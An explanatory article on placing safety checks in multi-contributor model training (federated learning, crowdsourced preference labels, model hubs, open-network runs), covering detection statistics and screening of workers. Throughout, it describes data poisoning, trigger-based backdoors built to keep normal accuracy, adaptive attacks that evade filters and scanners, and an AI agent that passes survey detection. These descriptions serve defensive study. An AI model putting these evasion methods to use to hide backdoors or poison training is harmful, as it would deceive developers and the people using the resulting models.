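# Where to place safety checks when many people or machines contribute to training a model

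## How many contributors train one model, and where their work can be checked

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the model does its task well. This takes data, computing power and often human judgement, and many developers get some of it from outsiders, such as people whose phones hold useful text, hospitals with patient records, paid workers who compare a chatbot's answers, and hobbyists who publish their own versions of a model. A contributor is any person, device or organisation that supplies data, judgements, computation or model weights to training that it does not run alone. Contributors provide things a developer could not easily get by itself, but they can also damage the model, by accident or on purpose.

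A developer can look for bad contributions at three points. A source check examines a contributor or a single contribution before the contribution is used in training. An aggregation check usually compares contributions with one another while the developer combines them. A finished-model check tests, scans or repairs the model after training. How much each check can do depends on what the checker can see, which varies a good deal with how the contributors work together.

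### Federated learning

Federated learning comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train models on what people type and photograph without collecting any of it. Their method, federated averaging, runs in rounds:

1. A server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current weights.
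2. Each participant trains its copy of the model on its own data, often for several passes.
3. The participant sends back the new weights or, what amounts to the same thing, its update: the change in the weights. The data stay on the device.
4. The server averages the results and starts the next round from the average.

The average gives more weight to participants with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

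Here $w_{t+1}^k$ is the set of weights that participant $k$ sends back in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples it holds, and $n$ is the total for all participants in the round. If only two phones take part, one with 300 examples and the other with 100, the first phone's weights count for three quarters of the average that becomes the new model.

The server never sees the data, so it has to take $n_k$ on trust. For this reason Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a test suite for attacks on federated learning, use a version that counts every participant equally:

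$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k$$

with $\Delta_k$ for the update of participant $k$ and $K$ for the number of participants in the round. (The formula leaves out a constant with which the server can shrink the whole step.) Nobody gains influence by overstating the size of a dataset any more. In their largest simulation, on text from the forum site Reddit, the server draws 100 of 83,293 users per round, and each of the 100 has a one per cent share in the average. A plain average still puts no limit on how large a single update may be.

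Keeping data on the device only partly protects privacy. McMahan and colleagues note that, for some simple language models, an update reveals exactly which words the user typed. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. This also prevents anyone from inspecting individual updates for tampering.

### Preference labels from crowdworkers

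Chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a language model toward answers that people prefer. A worker reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices, in some cases millions, and trains a second model on them, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe the usual link between scores and choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

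$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that people should prefer answer A about 73% of the time. Training sets the scores so that these probabilities fit the workers' choices as well as possible. In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the language model toward answers with high scores. A worker's judgement thus reaches the language model only by way of the reward model. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves.

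Unlike a federated server, the developer here sees everything a worker submits, but it has no correct answers to check the work against. Two careful people can prefer different answers to the same prompt, so a choice that looks odd may be sincere.

### Community fine-tuning

A model hub is a website where people publish and download models and datasets. A company might publish the weights of a base model on Hugging Face, the largest hub. A volunteer then trains the model further on some dataset and uploads the result, either as a complete model or as an adapter, a small file of added weights that changes how the base model behaves. Other people download that result and train it again, compress it, or merge it, which means computing one set of weights from several.

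*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces such lineages among 1.86 million models. One family begins with a language model from IBM and has 147 members over five generations. Eighteen of them derive directly from IBM's model, but only two of those eighteen have descendants. Most of the family therefore descends from one of those two models, and a fault in either could have passed to the models derived from it.

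No server runs this process and there are no rounds, but merging and selection both act as aggregation. In merging, somebody combines the weights of several contributors, much as a federated server does. In selection, a developer who picks one adapter out of fifty by download numbers, test scores or reputation in effect gives that adapter a weight of one and the others a weight of zero. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found a growing layer of intermediaries on Hugging Face who adapt and repackage other people's base models. It also found that a single account, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. A check by a popular account like this would protect far more people than the same check by an individual user.

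Records of where models came from are patchy. Laufer and colleagues found a model card, the standard description page, for about two thirds of models, and the cards tend to get shorter and more automated from one generation to the next. According to Longpre and colleagues, models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### Training over an open network

In a fourth and newer arrangement, strangers contribute computation over the internet to train a large model from scratch. The training data are typically public, but the organiser cannot see whether a remote machine did the work it reports.

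Early projects relied mostly on choosing whom to admit. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a volunteer run that took 22 days on consumer hardware and would have taken a standard eight-processor server over three months. The organisers kept a list of approved machines and assumed that all computations from them were correct. Two runs published in 2026 loosened admission in different ways.

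*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a model with 72 billion weights. Anyone with at least eight high-end data-centre processors could take part. Each participant held a full copy of the model, trained it on assigned data and uploaded a compressed update. A program called a validator scored the updates and picked at most 20 per round to average. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. On average, 24.4 were active at a time, and the validator selected 16.9. The difference is not a count of bad updates, because the organisers deliberately kept more participants active than they needed so that a replacement was always available.

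In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split a model of 8.6 billion weights into seven consecutive stages and gave each machine one stage. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Machines with the same stage average a small part of their weights every 20 steps. The operator, Pluralis Research, uses its own software to admit newcomers and verify the program they run, computes the averages on its own machines, and does not let contributors host the first or last stage. No contributor holds the complete model, but the operator's machines save copies of the stages during training, which should allow the operator to assemble and test the whole model.

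A federated server cannot repeat a participant's training because it lacks the data. An open-network organiser has the data and could in principle redo any piece of work to see whether the result matches, but this means doing the work twice. Checking that two files match takes much less work. CrowdGPT, a project that distributes starting weights for its own training software, publishes checksums (short codes computed from a file) so that people can confirm they have an exact copy. A matching checksum rules out a swapped or damaged file but doesn't show whether the original was any good.

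### What a checker can see

| Setting | Source check | Aggregation check | Finished-model check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | The participant's identity and what it reports about itself; no raw data | Each single update, or only the sum under secure aggregation | The final weights, often with little or no clean data for testing |
| RLHF crowdwork | Raw data: the prompt, both answers, the worker's choice and earlier choices | All workers' choices side by side, and the reward model trained on them | The final weights of the language model and the reward model |
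| Community fine-tuning | The published files; raw data only if the volunteer shares them | The weights of each model in a merge; for selection, also download counts, model cards and test scores | Often only the final weights, without a full history |
| Open-network training | The contributor's hardware and software, and the assigned data; not the computation | Each single update, or parts of the weights that each machine holds | The final weights, for anyone who holds all the parts |

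The entries for federated learning depend on assumptions on which researchers differ. Dao and colleagues assume a trustworthy server that sees every update in the clear but has no clean data of its own, since collecting such data would defeat the purpose of federated learning. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, allow the server a small clean dataset, 1% to 4% of the total, which might come from public sources or from users who agree to share. With that data, the server could try to repair the finished model, which Dao and colleagues' server could not. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, note that a server can see every update only where secure aggregation is absent.

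Specialists in federated learning often sort defences into pre-aggregation, in-aggregation and post-aggregation. The term "pre-aggregation" can mislead because it covers programs that filter out suspicious updates just before the server averages the rest. If such a filter works by comparing the updates in a round with one another, it is an aggregation check, and it fails when the server receives only the sum of the updates.

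### Four kinds of bad contribution

A well-meaning contributor can still make mistakes, such as mislabelling a medical scan or misreading an answer. Computers can also contribute bad work without anyone intending harm. In the run described by Avraham and colleagues, a computer that joins has usually downloaded weights that are already out of date, and averaging them in would undo some of the model's progress. The system therefore gives a new computer's weights no influence for its first 500 steps, while it catches up. Valid work can also be mistaken for an error. McMahan and colleagues stress that the data on one person's phone is not a representative sample of everyone's, so an unusual update may simply come from an unusual user.

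Low effort means doing the task carelessly: clicking at random, say, or handing the question to a chatbot. Liu and colleagues model it as a coin flip. Suppose a careful worker would choose answer A with probability $p$, and a particular worker takes care over a share $q$ of the comparisons. That worker then chooses A with probability

$$qp + \frac{1-q}{2}$$

If $p = 0.8$ and the labeler is careful half the time, the result is 0.65. Random clicking weakens the measured preference but doesn't reverse it, and enough additional labels can recover it. Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, though honest mistakes can also cause noise.

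Free-riders skip most of the work but want the reward for taking part, which may be money or access to the shared model. Raj P V and colleagues describe participants who train on a small part of their data, or who send random numbers made to look like an update. Some train on a small dataset and claim a large one. Under the original averaging formula, that claim also gives them more influence over the model, even if they don't want it. In an open network, a free-rider can copy somebody else's update, and the validator in the run by Lidin and colleagues checks for signs of this.

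Poisoning means submitting contributions intended to change the trained model in a harmful way. An attacker can poison the training data or alter the update directly, and can pose as many contributors where joining is easy. A poisoned contribution can do more harm than a careless one. Suppose 80% of careful workers prefer answer A to answer B. If one worker in ten flips a coin instead, A's share falls to 77%. If that same tenth always votes for B, A's share falls to 72%. A larger group that always votes for B could reverse the majority, which coin flips alone would not be expected to do.

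Some poisoning aims to make a model worse in general, and ordinary tests have a fair chance of detecting it. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In an example that Fenaux and colleagues use, the trigger is a white square in the corner of a picture. An image classifier with this backdoor might classify normal pictures as accurately as any other, yet answer "frog" when the square is present. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If someone adds the square to 200 pictures of things other than frogs, and the classifier answers "frog" for 180 of them, the rate is 90%. The attacker has good reason to preserve accuracy on normal pictures, because developers would not deploy a visibly damaged model. A developer who tests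 only on normal pictures could therefore measure high accuracy and miss the backdoor.

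## What a detection rate means at each checking point

A check's detection rate is the share of bad contributions, contributors or models that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of good ones that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a check that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Even together, the two rates are hard to compare between checking points because testers at different points count different things.

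### Items, contributors and models

A filter on training data checks individual items. *Witches' Brew* (2020), a paper about poisoning image classifiers, tests a filter that removes the most unusual tenth of a set of images. On average, the filter removed 248 poisoned images and 252 clean ones, where a random choice would have removed 200 and 300. These figures imply that 2,000 of the 5,000 images in the set were poisoned, so the filter removed about 12% of the poisoned images (its detection rate) and about 8% of the clean ones (its false-positive rate). About half of the images it removed were poisoned, but so was 40% of the whole set, so the filter did little better than chance.

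In federated learning, testers often measure detection by counting participants. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) reports a check that found nearly all malicious participants under four known attacks on a synthetic dataset and at least 80% on average under a fifth. The check did worse under a sixth. Scanners that check finished models give one verdict per model. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), DistScan, a scanner for models that locate objects in pictures, gave the right verdict on 96.3% of models in two groups of tests.

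No formula converts the detection rate at one checking point into the rate at another. Suppose that one contributor out of 50 poisons 40 training examples. A filter that removes 36 of them has a detection rate of 90%, but the other four reach the model and may be enough to create a backdoor. A check on contributors either catches this one or doesn't, and catching them removes all 40 examples. A scan of the finished model gives a single yes or no on whether it has a backdoor, and a yes doesn't identify who was responsible.

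Many papers on defences report only a fall in the attack success rate, with no detection rate. Often this is the only option, because a method that limits the influence of outliers may flag nobody. *FedLAD* (2025) compares federated defences by attack success as the malicious share of participants rises from 20% to 80%. Attack success is closer to what a developer cares about, but it can differ widely from detection. In one test by Dao and colleagues, a check flagged 99.3% of malicious updates and the trigger still worked every time, partly because triggers of that kind could fool the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning. Attack success also fluctuates during training. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise reporting only the last round, and use the average and spread over the last tenth of the rounds.

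Repairs need a measure that also counts the damage they do. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe one from TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

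A repair that cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 90% to 18% and lowers ordinary accuracy from 95% to 90% scores 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.76. Destroying the model would also remove the backdoor but score close to zero.

The programme settled on ROC-AUC as its measure for scanners. This is the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Testers can calculate it without choosing the score at which the scanner raises an alarm. Anyone who uses the scanner has to choose that score, and the scanner has no detection rate or false-positive rate until they do.

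### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 10,000 people contribute to a model and 1% of them are malicious. A check catches 90% of the malicious ones and has a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 malicious contributors, but also 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Of the 585 people it flags, about 15% are malicious.

Now run the same check on 100,000 adapters, of which 0.1% are bad. There are again 100 bad ones, and the check again flags 90. This time it also flags 4,995 good adapters, and under 2% of the alarms are real. The check is no worse than before; there are simply more good adapters for it to be wrong about. In general, if $b$ is the share of bad cases (the base rate), $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

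$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% among the contributors and to 0.09% among the adapters. Raising the detection rate would help much less. Even if the check caught every bad adapter, just under 2% of the alarms would be real.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the same problem for programs that watch computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson assumed two break-ins among 100,000 events a day. If a program catches every break-in and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, only about 2% are. Axelsson drew on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, and expected most people to stop trusting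 the alarms well before the share of real ones fell that low.

A "not flagged" result is much more informative. Of the 9,415 contributors who pass, ten are malicious, or about one in 940 instead of one in 100. A developer with plenty of contributors may therefore decide to drop everyone the check flags, even though this loses 495 honest people. That makes less sense if the check keeps flagging the same unusual but honest users, because the model then never learns from them. A model hub could hardly delete 4,995 good adapters to stop 90 bad ones, but it could put all the flagged adapters through a slower second check, which helps as long as the two checks don't make the same mistakes.

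Published tests usually contain far more bad cases than these examples. Nearly half the models in the TrojAI benchmark have backdoors, according to *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025). *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* tested its check with 10% to 40% malicious participants. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that such shares are implausible for large federated systems. Google's phone keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. The paper considers 0.1% realistic for attackers who poison data, and 0.01% for attackers who alter updates directly. Chen and colleagues allow 1% to 10%, and point out that selecting participants at random makes attacks harder. If a server randomly draws 10 of 100 participants per round, an attacker who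 wants a 99% chance of controlling at least four of the ten must control 71 of the 100.

The table applies the check from the example, with its 90% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate, to different base rates.

| Share of cases that are bad | Share of flagged cases that are bad | Where such a share occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | Roughly, the TrojAI benchmark |
| 10% | 67% | The upper end of what Chen and colleagues call realistic |
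| 1% | 15% | The contributors in the example |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | The adapters in the example; data poisoning according to Shejwalkar and colleagues |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | Altered updates according to Shejwalkar and colleagues |

Small tests give only a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. In one setting DistScan had a rate of 5.56%, which is what one false alarm among 18 clean models would give. With so few clean models, a tester cannot distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, but on a hub with 100,000 clean models those rates would produce about 1,000 and 100 false alarms. Even a scanner with a true rate of 15% would raise no false alarms on 18 clean models about one time in twenty.

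### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

In a fixed evaluation, the tester runs existing attacks against the check. An adaptive attacker knows the check and adjusts to it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it, and restricted only by the general limits of the test, such as how much data an attacker may control.

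The same check can pass one kind of evaluation and fail the other. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters that remove unusual items from training data. The filters stopped every existing attack they tried. They then designed three attacks to evade the filters. With 3% poisoned data, the error of a spam classifier rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. They gave the attacker unusual advantages, including access to all the clean training data and the test data, because a defender doesn't know in advance how much an attacker will find out.

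Researchers who test their own defence may not try hard enough to break it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested thirteen published defences against inputs altered to fool a finished model. They got around all thirteen, even though the papers proposing these defences had already attempted adaptive tests, which tailor the attack to the defence. No single strategy worked on every defence, so they doubt that a standard set of attacks can replace tailored ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which studies hidden instructions in text that an AI assistant reads, found that many academic evaluations still relied on attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

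Adaptive attacks don't always succeed. *EntropyScan* (2026) describes a scanner for models that handle both images and text. When the attacker trained a model to look normal to the scanner, the backdoor worked less well. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) reports a more mixed result for another scanner. Two evasion methods, each tried with 240 backdoored models, got past it to some extent, though one may reduce accuracy on normal inputs. In both papers the scanner's designers chose the attacks. Given what Tramèr and colleagues found, these results are weaker evidence than failed attacks by outsiders would be.

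Attackers can also settle for a backdoor that works less often. Reese and colleagues report a round of TrojAI on large language models in which four teams' scanners ranked every backdoored model above every clean one. Backdoors in that round had to work more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later tried the same scanners on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing. But in a round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the typical ROC-AUC by less than 0.05. The weaker backdoors in both rounds came from models that had missed the entry requirements, and none were built to evade a scanner. The official scores therefore cover only strong backdoors.

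The effect of an adaptive attack also depends on the base rate. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes an attack that three standard federated defences failed to detect once the attacker controlled more than 30% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tuned their attacks to the defence, but gave the attacker only 1% of the participants. With existing robust aggregation methods, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings. Their attacks aimed to lower accuracy in general, so the result doesn't show how well a backdoor would work at that rate.

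### Deming's inspection rule

Factories faced the question of where to check long before AI developers did. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a simple answer in his book *Out of the Crisis* (1986), which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains. Let $p$ be the share of defective parts in a delivery, $k_1$ the cost of inspecting one part, and $k_2$ the cost of repairing a product that contains a defective part. Inspecting every part costs $k_1$ per part. Inspecting none costs $p\,k_2$ per part on average. (Replacing a bad part costs the same either way and cancels out.) The cheapest policy is therefore to inspect everything if

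$$p > \frac{k_1}{k_2}$$

and otherwise nothing. One of Deming's examples is a television maker that spent 30 cents to test each circuit, while repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30. Testing would have paid off if more than 1% of the circuits were bad. In fact 0.015% were, and the company lost almost 30 cents on every circuit by testing them all. Deming had little patience for the compromise of inspecting a sample from each delivery. As Michel Baudin's blog (2017) recounts, he called it a waste of money that guaranteed defective products for some customers.

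For the 10,000 contributors in the earlier example, with 1% malicious, a check that costs $2 per person would be worth running if one malicious contributor does more than $200 of damage. This assumes a perfect check. If the check misses some bad contributors and rejects some good ones, and each wrongly rejected contributor costs $k_3$, the condition becomes

$$p\,d\,k_2 > k_1 + (1-p)\,f\,k_3$$

With the earlier rates and a loss of $20 for each honest person turned away, the damage would have to exceed about $330. This calculation is sensible for careless work if the rate of carelessness is fairly steady.

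Deliberate defects violate several of the rule's assumptions. Deming required a stable process, so even a factory that skips routine inspection should look at enough parts to know that $p$ isn't drifting. An attacker can behave well until the developer stops checking, so a low $p$ in the past is weak evidence that it will stay low, and the decision not to inspect may itself raise $p$.

The rule also assumes that the test of the final product catches every defective part, so $k_2$ covers only the cost of repair. A backdoor can pass that test, and the developer may then learn of it only after it has harmed someone. Nobody could have entered the cost of that harm into the formula beforehand.

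The rule also adds up defects one at a time, as though each did the same damage, but attackers can coordinate. One poisoned update in an average of 100 may change nothing while ten together install a backdoor, in which case $k_2$ has no single value. Koh and colleagues make a related point that filters for unusual data suit faults that arise independently, whereas an attacker can plan a group of items so that each looks normal.

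### The end-to-end argument

A second argument about where to place checks comes from computer networks. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) consider a file sent from computer A to computer B. A disk may misread it, a program may copy it wrongly, the network may lose part of it, or either computer may crash. Guarding every step would take a lot of work and still leave gaps. They propose that computer B read the stored copy back from its disk, compute a checksum and send it to computer A, which compares it with the original's checksum. If the two differ, A sends the file again.

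This final comparison catches accidental damage from any step, and only the two ends can make it. Checks along the way cannot replace it, but they can save time. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives intact only 37% of the time, so resending single lost messages is faster than resending whole files.

Saltzer and colleagues describe a network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that lacked the final check. It verified data on each hop between gateways, the computers that link one local network to another, and programmers assumed this meant the data would arrive intact. But one faulty gateway swapped two bytes in about every million while copying data in its own memory, where no check applied. The swaps corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand.

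A trained model can turn out badly even if every contribution passes its source check. The software may combine the updates incorrectly, or contributions that are harmless alone may do damage together. Only a check of the finished model covers both possibilities.

The finished-model check is much weaker than a checksum, however. Computer A has an exact reference for the file, but nobody knows what the weights of a correctly trained model should be, so a tester can only try some inputs or look for suspicious patterns. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, creating weaknesses that resemble backdoors and set off false alarms.

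Sending the file again works because failures are rare and mostly accidental. Repeating a training run costs far more, and if the same attacker contributes again, the second model may well have the same backdoor. To prevent this, the developer would need to know whose contribution to leave out, and the finished weights don't normally reveal that. Saltzer and colleagues observe that the lower levels of a system may have less information than the higher ones. In training, the lower levels often have more, because a check at the source may have access to who contributed what, and that information is lost once the developer combines the contributions.

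The argument also depends on trust between the two ends. *The end-to-end argument and application design*, a later paper by Clark and Marjory Blumenthal, makes this assumption explicit. An untrustworthy computer could corrupt a file and still return the checksum of the correct version. The original paper made some allowance for deliberate misbehaviour by accepting encryption inside the network as an extra barrier against programs that leak data on purpose. It also called the argument a guideline, not an absolute rule.

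When the ends of a network don't trust each other, Clark and Blumenthal expect checks to move to whatever point can do them most reliably, which may be between the ends. Their example is email. A spam filter on a mail server can compare messages to many recipients, while a filter on one person's computer can check only that person's mail. A federated server that compares updates has the same advantage.

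## Screening the people who give feedback

A developer that buys preference labels can see which account submitted each one, so it can check the workers as well as their answers. Before the paid work begins, a qualification test compares a candidate's answers with those of the developer's own staff. Identity checks, such as a request for an official document, are meant to stop one person from running several accounts. During the work, the developer can measure how often a worker agrees with an expert or with colleagues on the same task, and record how long each answer takes.

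### How OpenAI chose its workers in 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI selected about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates marked texts as sensitive or harmless, ranked several answers to the same prompt, and wrote their own answers to delicate prompts. The researchers did the first two tasks themselves to measure how often each candidate agreed with them, and graded the written answers from 1 to 7. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it also asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise offensive language. The researchers had no strict pass mark, but looked for about 75% agreement and an average grade of 6.

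The selected workers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired through the same two companies without a test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The test was meant to find people who notice harmful content, so the lower agreement doesn't mean it failed, but a developer who judged workers by agreement would have preferred the unscreened group. OpenAI used that group only to evaluate the finished model, not to train another for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much the screening improved InstructGPT.

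Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular workers. They divided the workers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by workers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to other workers, at least those who had passed the same test.

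Selecting raters by agreement became common. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), developers look for educated workers with excellent English, and some choose those who agree most with the researchers as "super raters".

### Why disagreement doesn't prove carelessness

Before InstructGPT, OpenAI had already seen low agreement between its researchers and hired workers. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had Scale AI's workers pick the best of four texts. The researchers chose the same text as the workers 38% of the time in a sentiment task and 46% of the time in a summary task, compared with 25% for random guessing. They noted that such low agreement made quality control harder for Scale AI, because many of the comparisons had no clear right answer.

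Liu and colleagues present several pairs of answers that they could not rank themselves. In one pair, both answers trace the history of the bed from simple platforms in ancient times to canopies in the Middle Ages and adjustable beds today. An inspector has no grounds for calling a worker's choice of either answer a mistake.

Agreement between workers is just as ambiguous. Suppose two workers agree on 73% of the pairs they both judge, about the same as in the InstructGPT team. We would expect this rate if both always take care and roughly 84% of people prefer the same answer in each pair. We would also expect it if every pair has an obviously better answer but each worker pays attention to only about two thirds of the pairs. The developer should keep both workers in the first case but probably replace them in the second.

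### Asking an expert or asking twice

In the coin-flip model by Liu and colleagues, $q$ is the share of comparisons that a worker takes care over, and $p$ is the probability that a careful worker chooses answer A. If an expert judges the same pair and chooses A with probability $p_e$, the two agree with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2q\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

On a pair that divides people evenly, $p - \frac{1}{2}$ is zero. The worker agrees with the expert half the time whether or not the worker was paying attention, so the inspector learns nothing from the pair.

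Liu and colleagues calculated how many answers an inspector must examine to distinguish a worker who always takes care from one who often doesn't. On three of four preference datasets, even an ideal inspector who knows exactly what share of people prefers each answer would need 100 to 500 answers per worker. The inspector would need far fewer on the fourth, which consisted mostly of clear-cut pairs. If each worker labels 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly check would mean examining hundreds of pairs per worker. A company that can afford this could have its expert inspectors do the labelling instead, but it would then need a way to check them.

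Their alternative, self-consistency monitoring, shows a worker some of the same pairs twice and counts how often the two answers match. A coin flipper matches half the time. A careful worker nearly always matches, except on a share $\delta$ of the pairs where the worker is so undecided that the second answer is a fresh guess. The probability of a match is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{q(1-\delta)}{2}$$

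This formula does not contain $p$, so the result does not depend on whether other people would agree with the worker. The table compares a worker who always takes care with one who does so 80% of the time. It assumes an expert who always picks the more popular answer and a $\delta$ of 0.02, a value Liu and colleagues use in their calculations. The last column gives roughly how many answers the developer must check to wrongly flag only 6% of fully careful workers and miss only 6% of the less careful ones.

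| Check | Always careful | Careful 80% of the time | Answers to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an expert, on pairs that split people 70 to 30 | 70% | 66% | 1,300 |
| Agreement with an expert, on pairs that split people 95 to 5 | 95% | 86% | 100 |
| Same answer both times | 99% | 89% | 40 |

Expert checks work much better on clear-cut pairs, which is one reason developers also mix in golden questions, tasks with a known answer. The check in the last row shows each worker 40 pairs twice and flags anyone who changes more than one answer. Repeating 100 pairs and allowing four changes would lower the two error rates to about 0.3% and 1.3%, but it would mean paying for 10% more labels for a worker who gives 1,000 a week.

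The advantage depends on assumptions that Liu and colleagues did not test on real workers. They simulated the repeated answers, and they expect $\delta$ to be small but did not measure it. A worker who recognises a repeated pair can also copy their earlier choice, even if it was careless. The larger weakness is that unreliable workers can be consistent. Someone who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice twice without reading either text. An attacker who always votes for the same kind of answer will also pass the check, as will, usually, a worker who gives every question to the same chatbot.

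### Workers who hand the task to a chatbot

OpenAI recruited labellers for InstructGPT before ChatGPT existed. A worker in a hurry can now use a chatbot to get a plausible answer to almost any task within seconds. Most of the evidence on how often workers do this comes from surveys and writing tasks, not from preference labelling.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using AI. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60% had. One case was enough to count, so these figures don't measure the share of answers written by AI. Researchers who worry about the problem may have been more likely to reply, while others may have missed cases. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in the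 survey.

The 44 researchers mostly relied on impressions to detect AI use. The most common signs, each mentioned by 28 of them, were a writing style typical of AI and unusually fast completion. Nineteen had noticed answers that were too fluent or generic, 14 had seen very similar texts from different workers, and 14 had found leftover formatting marks. Nine had heard about AI use from the workers themselves. Only five had used detection software, which Velutharambath and colleagues consider no more reliable than a person's judgement. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a study in which people recognised only about 40% of AI-written texts.

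Of the 44 researchers who found such answers, 25 removed them, 12 kept them with a label, 11 set them aside for separate analysis, and six used them like any other answers (some researchers did more than one of these). Seventeen rejected the workers' submissions, 17 blocked the workers, seven withheld payment, and 13 took no action against anyone. Thirty-one had taken precautions beforehand, mainly warnings and attention checks. All 31 still saw AI use, so these figures don't measure how often precautions succeed.

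An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it will get right, such as an instruction to tick a particular box. It catches people who click without reading, but a chatbot reads every question and so can pass. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* argues that such checks were never designed for an opponent that adapts to them. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that completes whole surveys by itself, keeping up an invented identity and keeping track of its earlier answers. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), every detection method he tried failed to identify the agent. In seven national polls before the 2024 US election, adding 10 to 52 of the agent's responses, at five cents each, would have been enough to reverse the predicted winner.

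Westwood showed that agents can pass, but not how many are taking surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 detection tests to several AI agents and to 211 people whom they met in person, then kept the five tests that many agents and few people failed. The best one checked how fast and how evenly the respondent typed, and whether text arrived with too few keystrokes. Others hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read, or asked for something that AI can do and most people can't. Of the people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests, while every commercial agent working from simple instructions failed at least one.

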